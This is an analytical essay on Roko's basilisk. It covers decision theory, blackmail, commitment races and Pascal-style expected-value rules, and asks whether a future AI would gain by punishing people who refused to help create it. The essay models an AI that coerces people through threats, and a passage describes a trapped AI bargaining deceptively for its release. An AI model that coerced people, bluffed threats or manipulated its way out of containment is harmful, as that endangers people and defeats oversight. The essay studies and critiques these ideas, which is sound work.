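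*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more ordinary example. A player draws a card that is either High or Low, and she loses more money the more strongly her opponent suspects that it is High. If she draws Low, she would like to show it. But her expected loss is 50 cents if she always shows Low cards, because her opponent will know that any hidden card is High, and 25 cents if she never shows a card. Before the draw, she would want to commit to never showing her card, and an updateless player keeps a Low card hidden even after seeing it.

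But the card player and the hitchhiker both existed before they learned the fact they later set aside. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz devised a case in which an agent sets aside the fact that he exists. In the version retold in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a man is deciding whether to have children and is sure they would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. If his father followed FDT, and FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born. FDT therefore seems to advise him to have children and be miserable, even though he already exists.

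Many people would take this as a reason to reject the advice. In his review of the FDT paper, Schwarz recalls the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. Being the kind of person who would do something foolish may be useful, but the act is still foolish. The FDT defender in the debate suggests asking which decision theory one would want to follow, knowing that one might face such a problem. That is a fair question to ask a hitchhiker before he meets the driver, but it is harder to ask of an AI that does not exist yet and so cannot want anything.

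Bob could try to imagine what he would have wanted if he had known how people think about future AIs, how easily they are frightened and the downsides of punishing them, but not whether he would exist. No one has ever been in that position. The result also depends on how much of his knowledge he ignores. If he ignores even the fact that he is the AI and not one of the people it might punish, he has to consider that he might be a refuser, which makes the policy look much worse.

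Another limit, noted in *Embedded Agency*, is that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. An AI that grows out of a simple program may never have had an earlier self that understood what a refuser was.

The argument over these cases may be partly about what a decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as stuck, each relying on intuitions it will not give up, and proposes reading theories like FDT as theories about commitment. This helps with the hitchhiker, who would gladly have committed himself in the desert, but not with Bob, who could not have committed to anything before he existed.

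An AI could still be updateless about its own existence, by design or by accident, but greater intelligence would not necessarily make it so. *Functional Decision Theory* explains that a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any already under way. For an AI that started out with CDT, people's decisions about whether to create it would belong to a problem already under way. The AI might reliably honour bargains made after the rewrite but ignore every prediction made before it.

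### When a policy of punishing pays

Even if the AI is updateless in the way the argument needs, it still has to check whether the benefits of a policy of punishing people outweigh its drawbacks. That depends on how many people the policy would persuade to help build it.

Let *x*₁ be the share of people who contribute when the AI really is a punisher, and *x*₀ the share who contribute when it is not. Among *N* people, a policy of punishing brings in *N*(*x*₁ − *x*₀) extra contributors, each worth *b* to the AI. It also leaves *N*(1 − *x*₁) refusers, and the AI loses *k* by punishing each of them. The number of people cancels out, so punishing pays only if

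(*x*₁ − *x*₀)*b* > (1 − *x*₁)*k*.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, 10 per cent of whom would contribute even if the AI were not a punisher. Each extra contributor adds 50 to the AI's payoff, and each punishment subtracts 1.

| Share contributing to a real punisher (*x*₁) | Extra contributors | Gain to the AI | Cost of punishing refusers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 900 | −900 |
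| 0.11 | 10 | 500 | 890 | −390 |
| 0.12 | 20 | 1,000 | 880 | +120 |

The policy starts to have a net benefit when 118 of the 1,000 people contribute, only 18 more than would have contributed anyway. An AI that follows CDT would ignore the third column and consider only the loss from the policy.

A powerful AI might need very few resources to punish people. If *k* were 0.01 instead of 1, a single extra contributor would bring in 50, while punishing the other 899 people would use about 9. The AI could also punish only one in ten refusers, chosen at random, which would use a tenth of the resources, although the smaller risk would presumably frighten fewer people. The objection that punishment wastes resources is therefore not decisive against an updateless AI, which might accept a small waste for a larger gain.

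But no saving of this kind helps if *x*₁ and *x*₀ are equal. The AI then gains nothing by punishing, so the policy leaves it worse off if there is at least one refuser and punishing has any downside for the AI.

### Telling a punisher from a bluffer

The share *x*₀ includes both people who would contribute if nobody were afraid and people who contribute because they fear an AI that is in effect bluffing, since it would not punish them.

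Suppose that a rumour about the basilisk frightens 400 out of 1,000 people into contributing, and that they cannot tell what the AI would really do. All 400 contribute whether the AI is a punisher or a bluffer, and their help is worth 20,000 to it either way. The punisher then loses 600 by punishing everyone else, while the bluffer loses nothing. If the rumour had frightened 900 people, the AI would have gained far more, but it would still have had no reason to punish the other 100.

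Yudkowsky's objection about bluffing applies even to an AI that follows his own kind of decision theory. He compares the basilisk with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates and trusts him to do the same. To be safe from this, the other player needs to know very well how he thinks. The AI would defect by letting people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. Yudkowsky allows that two AIs might be able to rule out such tricks if they knew enough about each other and badly wanted to cooperate.

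This objection combines with his other one, that no human being has that knowledge. The AI would rather bluff, and people could not detect the bluff, so their choices cannot depend on whether it is bluffing.

Even someone who has an AI's code might not be able to tell whether it will keep its word. Suppose that someone has trapped a dangerous AI, which offers her half the universe if she lets it out. She studies its code, finds much of it baffling, and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50 per cent. Her expected share is still a quarter of the universe, so she lets it out. But she would have released any AI that looked like this one, including those that meant to cheat her, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its word. Her estimate may have been sensible given what she knew, but it did not depend on what this particular AI would do. People who fear the basilisk have even less evidence,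 since nobody has written its code.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes a more general version of this objection, arguing that the supposed partners in acausal trade know nothing about each other and that each would have more possible partners to consider than there are atoms in the visible universe. This is too strong for the basilisk, because the AI would come from the same planet as its targets, perhaps within their lifetimes, and might have detailed records of what they said and did. But those records would only help the AI understand people, and the threat requires people to understand the AI.

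They might not need to understand it very well, however. *Functional Decision Theory* notes that a poor prediction weakens the dependence without removing it. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would contribute anyway, and another 20 per cent would contribute only if they judged the AI to be a real punisher. If those people recognise a punisher 55 per cent of the time, and mistake a bluffer for one 45 per cent of the time, then *x*₁ is 12 per cent and *x*₀ is 10 per cent. With these figures, which are in the last row of the table, the AI gains by punishing, even though people's judgement is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

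The objection therefore has to be that people are no more likely to expect punishment from an AI that would carry it out than from one that is bluffing. This is a stronger claim than saying that no one can predict a superhuman mind accurately. It is still reasonable for a machine that nobody has designed, because the arguments and stories that make people afraid would be the same in either case.

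The AI would also have to work out how far those guesses had depended on its decision. *Functional Decision Theory* calls finding such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Its formula for choosing an act assumes they are already known, and nobody yet has a general method for finding them. An advanced AI might find a method, but it could then discover that people's fear had never depended on its decision.

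### Could a rough prediction be enough?

Someone who finds the basilisk plausible can answer that people do not need to model the whole AI, because most of a superhuman mind would have nothing to do with the decision to punish. They only need to understand that if people expect punishment, more of them will help, so an AI that wants to exist should punish. A human can follow that reasoning as well as an AI can. Similarly, a person who has never looked inside a calculator can know what it will show for 6288 + 1048 by doing the sum herself.

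This reply is better than it may seem. It explains how Alice could do without Bob's code, and it fits the idea behind FDT that two very different systems can carry out the same reasoning. It also answers the suggestion that the AI might follow the argument to its conclusion and then ignore it. The AI and the person should both accept the argument if it is sound, so if the AI had a good reason to ignore it, the argument was unsound and the person who believed it made a mistake.

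But someone who predicts a calculator knows that it is adding. To predict the AI in the same way, she would have to know that it was updateless about its own existence, that it valued existing enough, and that it did not care much about its victims. She would also need to know whether other people's choices depended on its decision. The short argument establishes none of this and only describes what an AI would do if all these things were true. Most of the AIs people might build would not fit that description.

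The argument also leaves out a step in the AI's reasoning. An AI that concluded that punishment would make people help could easily go on to conclude that they would help just as much if it only seemed likely to punish. This second step is no harder to follow than the first, and people have thought of it since 2010. Someone who reproduced all of the AI's reasoning would therefore expect a bluff. If she stops before the second step, her prediction fits punishers and bluffers equally well, so it cannot make *x*₁ larger than *x*₀.

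People who live before the AI exists cannot see whether it will decide to punish or to bluff. They are reasoning about AIs in general, so they will reach the same conclusion whichever kind eventually arrives, and the AI's own decision does not affect that conclusion. She would therefore be wrong to think that the AI has to punish because people would otherwise work out that it was bluffing and stop contributing.

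People's fear of a future AI gives it a reason to punish them only if they would have been less afraid of an AI that was going to spare them. Defenders of the basilisk sometimes point to people who are still troubled by the idea after reading all the objections. Their distress is real, and some may act on it, but they are just as troubled if the future AI turns out to be harmless, so their fear adds as much to *x*₀ as to *x*₁.

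People could learn more about an AI as it neared completion. Its builders might publish the design, or let outsiders test early versions for signs of vindictiveness. The evidence would not have to be very good, as the example of 55 and 45 per cent showed. But people would then be responding to a design and early versions that existed in their own time, and to builders who were free to change them. Alice could talk to the people writing Bob's code instead of having to imagine him.

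## Whether it is rational to refuse to give in

Alice gave in to Bob, but if she had been certain to keep her money whatever his code said, he would have had no reason to punish her. The argument for refusing is that nobody has a reason to threaten a person who is known never to give in. This argument holds only if the threatener knows the target's policy and acts differently because of it.

### Blackmail by a good predictor

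In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this idea to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The target receives a letter telling him that the program is running.

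Under CDT, he should pay, because he will now lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses. He should also pay under evidential decision theory. The blackmailer can foresee this, so people who follow either theory get the letter and lose $1,000. An FDT agent instead compares the policies of paying and refusing. He gets the letter if his policy is to pay, but if his policy is to refuse, the blackmailer foresees it and never starts the program. He would therefore refuse, even after getting the letter. A CDT agent can also see the advantage of a policy of refusing, and would pay in advance for a way to bind himself to it.

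But FDT doesn't advise refusing every threat. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes 9 refusers in 10,000 for payers. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 he would lose by paying, so the FDT agent refuses even when he knows he is one of the nine. If she made 11 mistakes in 10,000, the average loss would be $1,100 and he would pay. (The paper gives this second error rate as 0.011 per cent, apparently a slip for 0.11, since the two policies break even at 0.1.) The break-even rate is the payment divided by the harm, so for a given payment, the greater the threatened harm, the lower the error rate must be for refusing to be worthwhile.

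This blackmailer is easy to deter because she would suffer so much herself if the target refused. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so she has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that he will pay. Even someone who gave in 99 times out of 100 would be a bad target, since the blackmailer would lose an average of $9,010 by starting the program.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Benja Fallenstein make an AI the victim. The AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has a copy of its code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day, but he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT advises paying.

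Soares and Fallenstein call a harder version retro-blackmail. After the researcher obtains the AI's original code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself, and could become an agent that never pays. A CDT agent would decline, because it thinks that the researcher's prediction depends on the old copy and that nothing it does now can affect what that copy would do. If the virus is coming anyway, it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. They calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

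A version of CDT that chose a policy in advance would still pay. To avoid this, the AI also has to recognise that the old copy, facing the same choice about rewriting itself, will make the same decision. An agent that follows updateless decision theory recognises this, so it rewrites itself and the researcher leaves it alone.

Someone who fears the punisher might similarly worry that the AI could judge her by things she wrote before she decided to refuse. According to CDT, her decision can't change what those records show. According to FDT, if the records were good enough to predict her, they would already show that she was going to refuse. But old emails are a much poorer guide to a person's decisions than source code is to a program's.

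Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an extortionist who doesn't threaten to do anything. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor then writes to say that he would send this letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. Evidential decision theory advises paying, because people who get the letter and pay never have termites. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites and would only give her good news, so CDT and FDT both advise her to keep the money. Someone is doing much the same as paying the predictor if she contributes to the punisher because she would hate to discover that she is the sort of person who refuses.

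### Becoming a refuser and refusing now

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes an armed robber who breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber tells the man to open his safe within five minutes or he will start shooting the man's children. Opening it might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly and obviously insane. He says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to continue. The robber can't force him to open the safe, and has no better option than to run.

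Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that his behaviour under its influence is irrational. It is also dangerous, since he might hurt the children himself. The plan depends on the robber noticing the drug's effect. If the drug had made the man immune to threats without any outward sign, the robber would probably have started shooting.

FDT treats the refusal itself as rational. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a man who has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The man knows he will never be in such a position again, so he can't gain a useful reputation by refusing. An FDT agent would point out that people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." An engineer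 might do well to build an agent that refuses, but the man isn't choosing how to build himself.

The example is less damaging to FDT than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then under FDT the victim should refuse only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, and should otherwise pay the dollar. But Schwarz's objection still applies when the blackmailer is that accurate. Someone with a policy of refusing would very occasionally get the letter by mistake, and under FDT he should then accept ruin to save a dollar.

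A commenter argued that this could never happen to an FDT agent if the blackmailer predicted perfectly. Schwarz replied that he had meant an extremely reliable but fallible blackmailer. Another reader passed on the suggestion that the man, like Bob, might exist only in someone else's prediction. Schwarz said he was sure he was the real version of himself. He accepts that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises, and that selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following FDT.

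Schwarz also suggests a way to deter blackmailers without giving up CDT. A man might be so proud that he would rather be ruined, and ruin the blackmailer too, than pay. Refusing would then be rational under CDT, because he cares about more than his losses. Blackmailers who knew this would leave him alone. His pride works in the same way as a taste for revenge in the AI.

This disagreement matters less for the basilisk than for ordinary blackmail. The man in Schwarz's example will certainly be ruined if he refuses. Someone who has just heard of the punisher has received no blackmail letter, and the AI hasn't decided anything because it doesn't exist. If she follows CDT and expects the AI to follow it too, she keeps her money because she expects the AI not to punish refusers. If she follows FDT, she may refuse so that the AI has nothing to gain by punishing her. The two theories could lead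 her to different choices if, say, builders had already locked the punishment into the AI's hardware. Under CDT she might then have reason to pay, while under FDT she would also consider whether the builders would have included the punishment if they had expected people like her to refuse.

### When the threatener commits first

A threatener can also refuse to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one of them visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash. A reputation for never swerving no longer helps the second driver, because the first driver can't respond to it.

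Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), argues that agents who care only about consequences may race to make commitments like this. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to other agents' commitments once they learn of them. Each agent therefore wants to commit before finding out what the others have done.

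An agent is ahead in the race if the other takes its commitment as settled and adjusts to it, whichever commits first. So people can't be sure of winning just because they live before the punisher. An updateless AI might adopt a policy of punishing refusers whatever their policy was, expecting them to foresee this and give in. A person might decide to refuse whatever the AI's policy was, expecting the AI to foresee that. If both did this, they would be like two drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown away their steering wheels. The AI would punish the person, and neither would gain anything.

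Commitments can also lead to conflict even when both sides mean well. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. They would have done better to think longer before committing, but each feared that the other would commit first.

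One objection is that people rarely fight ruinous battles over threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself to a threat just by changing its code, and that other agents might find it harder to retaliate. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to it. He calls his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, so they are better read as a warning about what could happen than as a forecast.

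*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that being updateless wouldn't end these races. An updateless agent can avoid some foolish commitments by planning for many contingencies. But it still has a reason to limit how much its decisions depend on what others decide, and this can lead two agents to make incompatible demands.

He also points out that agents may have good reason to risk a fight that both will regret. Suppose a threatener gains 10 when a target gives in and loses 50 when it has to follow through. If it believes that nine targets in ten will give in, it expects to gain 4 from each threat. It will therefore make the threat, and when it meets a target who refuses, both will suffer. Her policy of refusing doesn't protect her because the threatener can't tell her from the other nine. Even so, DiGiovanni thinks smart agents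 will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

An agent can't escape this problem by always responding to what it learns, because others could exploit that. If it never responds, it will get into fights it could have avoided. The right balance depends on which other agents it is likely to meet, and it may have to decide before it knows much about them.

Yudkowsky is more confident that refusing is rational. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), he argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one. A rock can't respond to threats, so nobody has a reason to threaten it. He says an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish an agent for the way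 it makes decisions. *Functional Decision Theory* calls such problems unfair and accepts that no decision theory does best in all of them.

The punisher isn't an exception of this kind, because it punishes people for refusing to help, however they reached that decision. But comparing someone who refuses to a rock assumes the threatener notices that threats won't influence them. A threatener that has already bound itself to punish refusal will do so anyway.

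### Telling a threat from an offer or a deterrent

Someone who wants to refuse threats but accept offers has to tell them apart. The shopkeeper can do this by comparing the man's proposal with what would have happened if the man had never come in.

This baseline works well for strangers, who usually leave each other alone, but less well when people owe each other something. Suppose a child is drowning and a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull her out. Her parents are better off than if he had never come along, but most people would call his demand extortion because he ought to save her for free. In a firefighters' strike, the city and the union might each accuse the other of holding lives to ransom, because each uses as its baseline what it thinks the other already owes it.

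Another way to tell whether a demand is a threat is to ask what the person making it would do if he believed the other person couldn't respond to incentives. An extortionist who thought the shopkeeper would never pay would leave her windows alone, so his demand is a threat. A baker who thought a customer would never pay would keep his bread, so asking for money is not a threat. But this test oddly favors cruel people. If the extortionist taught himself to enjoy breaking windows, he would break them even if she couldn't respond, and his demand would count as an offer to stop.

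Deterrence is also hard to separate from threats. A government that promises to jail burglars is threatening to harm people unless they do what it wants. So is a shopkeeper who says she will report anyone who tries to extort money from her. If burglars never gave in to threats, they would ignore the law. People usually distinguish the two by saying that a burglar has no right to what he takes. But then agents who disagree about rights could each see themselves as deterring the other, as Kokotajlo's two AIs do.

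The basilisk is a threat by either of the first two tests. The AI makes refusers worse off than if it had left them alone, and it would have no reason to punish them if it thought that nobody could foresee the punishment. But Roko's benevolent AI might claim to be enforcing a duty. If everyone had a duty to give all their spare money to prevent human extinction, punishing those who kept it might resemble punishing a driver who leaves the scene of an accident. Few people believe in such a demanding duty, and even fewer would accept torture as the penalty for neglecting it. Someone who accepted both would need a better reason to refuse than that the AI was blackmailing her.

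A policy of refusing could not deter an AI that punished people simply because it enjoyed revenge. Such an AI would not be punishing people to get their help, so it would hurt refusers even if it thought they could never have responded to a threat. In this respect it would be more like the shopkeeper's rotten window frames, which will fall out in a storm however determined she is.

### Giving in some of the time

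There is a compromise between always refusing and always giving in. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and a second player can accept the division or leave them both with nothing. If the second player accepts any offer, they will soon get offers of $1. Rejecting anything below an equal share encourages fair offers, but leaves the second player with nothing whenever the first offers less.

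Instead, she could accept low offers often enough to get something from them, but not often enough to make them more profitable for the other player than an equal split. If he offers her $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, so on average he gets slightly less than the $5 he would get by offering an equal split. If he offers only $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below five in nine.

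The same method works in Chicken. Suppose a crash gives each driver −100. If only one driver swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, so we can treat 2 as the fair share. If one driver commits to driving straight and the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver gets 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average.

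| How often the target gives in | Threatener's average result | Target's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 5.00 | −1.00 |
| 98% of the time | 2.90 | −2.98 |
| 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| Never | −100.00 | −100.00 |

If the target gives in 97 per cent of the time, the threatener gets 1.85, which is less than his fair share, so he would have done better to toss the coin. Against a committed driver, the target does worse than if he always gave in, but much better than if he never gave in. His policy is worthwhile if, because of it, at least half of the drivers who would have threatened him toss a coin instead.

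Refusing unfair demands only some of the time also makes disagreements about fairness less dangerous. Two drivers with slightly different ideas of a fair share would crash occasionally, instead of every time as they would if they always refused.

But the target has to carry out the refusals. In 3 per cent of cases he must drive straight into the other car, although swerving would leave him 99 better off. Schwarz's objection applies here too, because at that moment he gains nothing from having had a good policy. The threatener also has to know the policy and believe it, and the target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain or lose. If he has no idea, he can't work out how often to give in, and the safe way to avoid rewarding threats is to refuse them all.

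The compromise works in Chicken because a crash is so bad for the threatener, but the punishing AI would lose much less. In the two-move game, it gains 10 from a contributor and loses 1 by punishing a refuser. To make the threat unprofitable, a person would have to contribute less than one time in eleven. If punishing lowered the AI's payoff by only 0.01, she would have to contribute less than about one time in a thousand, which is hardly different from always refusing. Nobody knows these payoffs for an AI that doesn't exist, so she can't work out a suitable probability.

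### What refusal can do against the punisher

The LessWrong post *iran and fdt* says FDT provides one of the strongest formal arguments for never giving in to threats. A commenter objects that FDT recommends this only when the threatener can simulate the target well and acts on the result, which "almost never applies". The mechanical blackmail calculations support this objection, since an error rate of 11 in 10,000 was enough to make paying the better policy.

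If the punishment would be a million times worse than contributing, functional decision theory (FDT) would advise refusing only if a policy of refusing left less than a one in a million chance of punishment. A person can't reasonably claim that her resolve to refuse is enough to make the chance that low. But it could also be that low because the AI might never exist or never punish anyone.

What the AI knows about the person it threatens matters, as well as what she knows about the AI. Suppose it can reconstruct how she made her decision. If she refused on principle, it will find that no threat would have moved her. If she refused because she couldn't tell whether an AI would punish her or was bluffing, it will find that its policy made no difference to her. In both cases it gains nothing from a policy of punishing her. So she doesn't need to be immune to threats, like Parfit's drugged man,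 because being unable to tell whether a threat is real can make threatening her just as pointless.

A person who could have recognised a real punisher would be in a more difficult position. A good model of her would show what she would have done under pressure, so promising to refuse would not help her if she would really have given in. However, because she lives before the AI, she can leave it evidence without announcing anything. If she refuses for years, the AI can learn this from ordinary records, and even under CDT her behaviour can affect its later decision.

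If the AI never models her, her refusal can't deter it. It might lack the records to do so, or it might have settled on a policy without considering anyone's response. Her decision and the AI's would then be independent, so FDT would give her no special reason to refuse. Under FDT, as under CDT, she should treat the chance of punishment as fixed and compare the expected harm with what she would have to give up.

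Someone who refuses would keep whatever she would have contributed, and she would not have helped create an AI that tortures people. If her help would have made a difference, the AI would also be less likely to exist. These benefits don't depend on the AI knowing anything about her. But if the AI came to exist anyway and its policy was to punish every refuser, it would punish her however good her reasons had been.

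## What one person should do, given the odds

If a person's refusal can't deter the punisher, she has to treat the threat like any other danger and compare what she would lose by contributing with what she might lose by refusing. So far, *q* has combined the chance that the AI comes to exist with the chance that it then punishes a refuser. Separating the two helps here, because her contribution would change the first.

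### A rule for contributing

Let *p* be the chance that the punisher comes to exist without her help. From here on, *q* is only the chance that, if it exists, it punishes her for refusing. *L* is still her loss from the punishment, and *H* is any other harm the AI does. If she refuses, her expected loss is *p*(*qL* + *H*).

If she contributes, she gives up *c* for certain, and her help raises the AI's chance of existing by a small amount, *d*. Let *e* be the chance that the AI, if it exists, punishes her even though she contributed, perhaps for giving too little. Let *r* be the chance that a different AI arrives and punishes her for having contributed, and suppose this punishment would be just as bad. Her expected loss is then *c* + (*p* + *d*)(*eL* + *H*) + *rL*.

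She should contribute only if refusing has the larger expected loss. Both expressions include *pH*, the harm she can expect whatever she does, so it drops out. What remains is the rule that she should contribute only if

*p*(*q* − *e*)*L* > *c* + *d*(*eL* + *H*) + *rL*.

The left side is the punishment she can expect to avoid by contributing. It depends on the gap between *q* and *e*, so an AI certain to torture everybody would give her no reason to help it. On the right side, *d*(*eL* + *H*) is the extra harm she can expect from making the AI more likely, and *rL* is her risk from an AI that punishes contributors.

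She has little control over *p*, which depends mostly on how many other people contribute, and *q* may be close to zero because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing refusers. But small chances can still satisfy the rule if *L* is large enough.

*H* is negative if, apart from the punishment, the AI does more good than harm. Roko's benevolent AI would save lives, so anyone who cares about those lives has a reason to make it more likely. Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* argues more broadly that AI might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die out because it never built an AI that could have saved it. Leben treats both as infinite losses that cancel out, so that ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, are enough to favour building AI. The cancelling is doubtful, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value, and two equally enormous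 finite losses cancel only if they are equally likely. Still, he is right that nobody can assume *H* is positive. But a negative *H* would be a reason to help any AI that did good, and an AI that did the same good without torturing anyone would be better.

### A worked example

Suppose *p* is 0.01, *q* is 0.001, *L* is 1,000,000,000 and *c* is 5,000, and every other term is zero. By contributing, the person gives up 5,000 and avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or 10,000. She should therefore contribute, even though her chance of being punished if she refuses is only 1 in 100,000.

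Now let *r* be 0.00001, which is also one chance in 100,000. Contributing adds a further expected loss of 10,000, which brings her total expected loss to 15,000, so she should refuse. Refusing is better whenever *r* is above one in 200,000.

The other quantities can change the result too. In the table, each row starts from the original example and changes only the values shown.

| Change to the example | Expected punishment avoided | Expected cost of contributing | Better choice |
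|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5,000 | Contribute |
| *q* = 0.0004 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Refuse |
| *e* = 0.0006 | 4,000 | 5,000 | Refuse |
| *r* = 0.00001 | 10,000 | 15,000 | Refuse |
| *d* = one in a billion, *H* = 8 trillion | 10,000 | 13,000 | Refuse |
| *d* = one in a billion, *H* = −8 trillion | 10,000 | −3,000 | Contribute |

*H* would be 8 trillion if the AI made each of 8 billion people worse off by 1,000 and the person cared about each of them as much as about herself. In the last row, the AI makes them all better off by the same amount, and she should contribute even if she isn't afraid of it.

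Nobody knows any of these values. Changing *q* from one in 1,000 to one in 2,500 reverses the advice, and no one could tell those two chances apart for a machine that doesn't exist. Contributing is the better choice in the first row mainly because the example makes the punishment 200,000 times as bad as the sacrifice.

### When the threatened loss is enormous

If *L* is a trillion instead of a billion, the person avoids an expected loss of 10 million by contributing, and the 5,000 she gives up hardly matters. As *L* grows, *c* and *dH* become negligible beside it. If contributors are safe from the punisher, so that *e* is zero, the rule reduces to *pq* > *r*, and she only has to compare her chance of being punished for refusing with her chance of being punished for contributing.

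Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, reasoned similarly about God. In the version of his argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, a person who wagers for God receives an infinite reward if God exists, and everything else she could gain or lose is finite. Any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so she should wager for God unless she puts the chance that he exists at zero.

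Infinite values, however, make it hard to rank choices by their expected value. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek point out that half of infinity is still infinity, so someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected reward as a believer. So does someone who ignores the argument, because there is some chance that she will end up believing anyway. An infinite punishment would create the same problem. Even a devoted contributor has some chance of being mistaken for a refuser, so his expected loss would also be infinite, and he would seem no better off than someone who gave nothing.

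A machine with limited energy probably couldn't punish anyone forever, so *L* is more likely to be enormous than infinite. Yudkowsky showed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that enormous finite numbers cause trouble too. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each an exponent of the one below. The number in the threat is much larger. Yet it takes only a few symbols to write, so an AI that assigned lower probabilities to claims with longer descriptions would not lower the threat's probability nearly enough to offset the number of deaths. Yudkowsky had no solution, but wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay.

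In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who forgot his gun offers Pascal a reward for his wallet instead. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the man would take the wallet and bring back ten times the 10 livres in it. He thinks it much less likely that the man would bring back 20,000 livres, since the man probably doesn't have that much money. Then the mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has them and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

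Pascal sensibly trusted the mugger less as the sums of money grew, but he stopped doing so once magic came into it. Someone who imagines worse and worse punishments while leaving *q* unchanged makes the same mistake. A trillion years of torture would use more of the AI's resources than an hour of it, so the AI would need a stronger reason to inflict it. If a punishment ten times as bad is also ten times less likely, *qL* stays the same. But nothing guarantees that *q* will fall that fast, and Yudkowsky's example shows how easily someone can name a harm too large for the fall in *q* to offset.

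The muggers also speak to their victims, which the punisher can't do. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. A third objected that the mugger may not behave like other people if he has magic powers, and has just told an outrageous lie for money if he doesn't. The mugger's word is therefore very weak evidence, but the person who fears the basilisk has no such word to go on.

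*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that a policy of refusing threats would protect someone from Yudkowsky's mugger but not from Bostrom's, who makes an offer. So a person with that policy who thought a future AI might reward contributors would still have to weigh the odds.

### Rival gods and their probabilities

The most common objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot said an imam could argue the same way, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions another possibility, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who might punish people for wagering on him and reward those who don't. In the rule, the equivalent is an AI that punishes contributors, and *r* is the chance that such an AI exists and does so.

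In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Craig Duncan argues that the mere possibility of such a god isn't enough to defeat Pascal, even with infinite stakes. He imagines drawing a marble from an urn that holds one white marble and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if the marble is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have the same expected value, yet it would be absurd not to prefer the first. Duncan therefore replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number. The choice between two gods then depends on which is more likely, just as the choice about the punisher depends on whether *pq* is greater than *r*. Similarly, an AI that punishes contributors can defeat the basilisk only if it is about as likely as the punisher.

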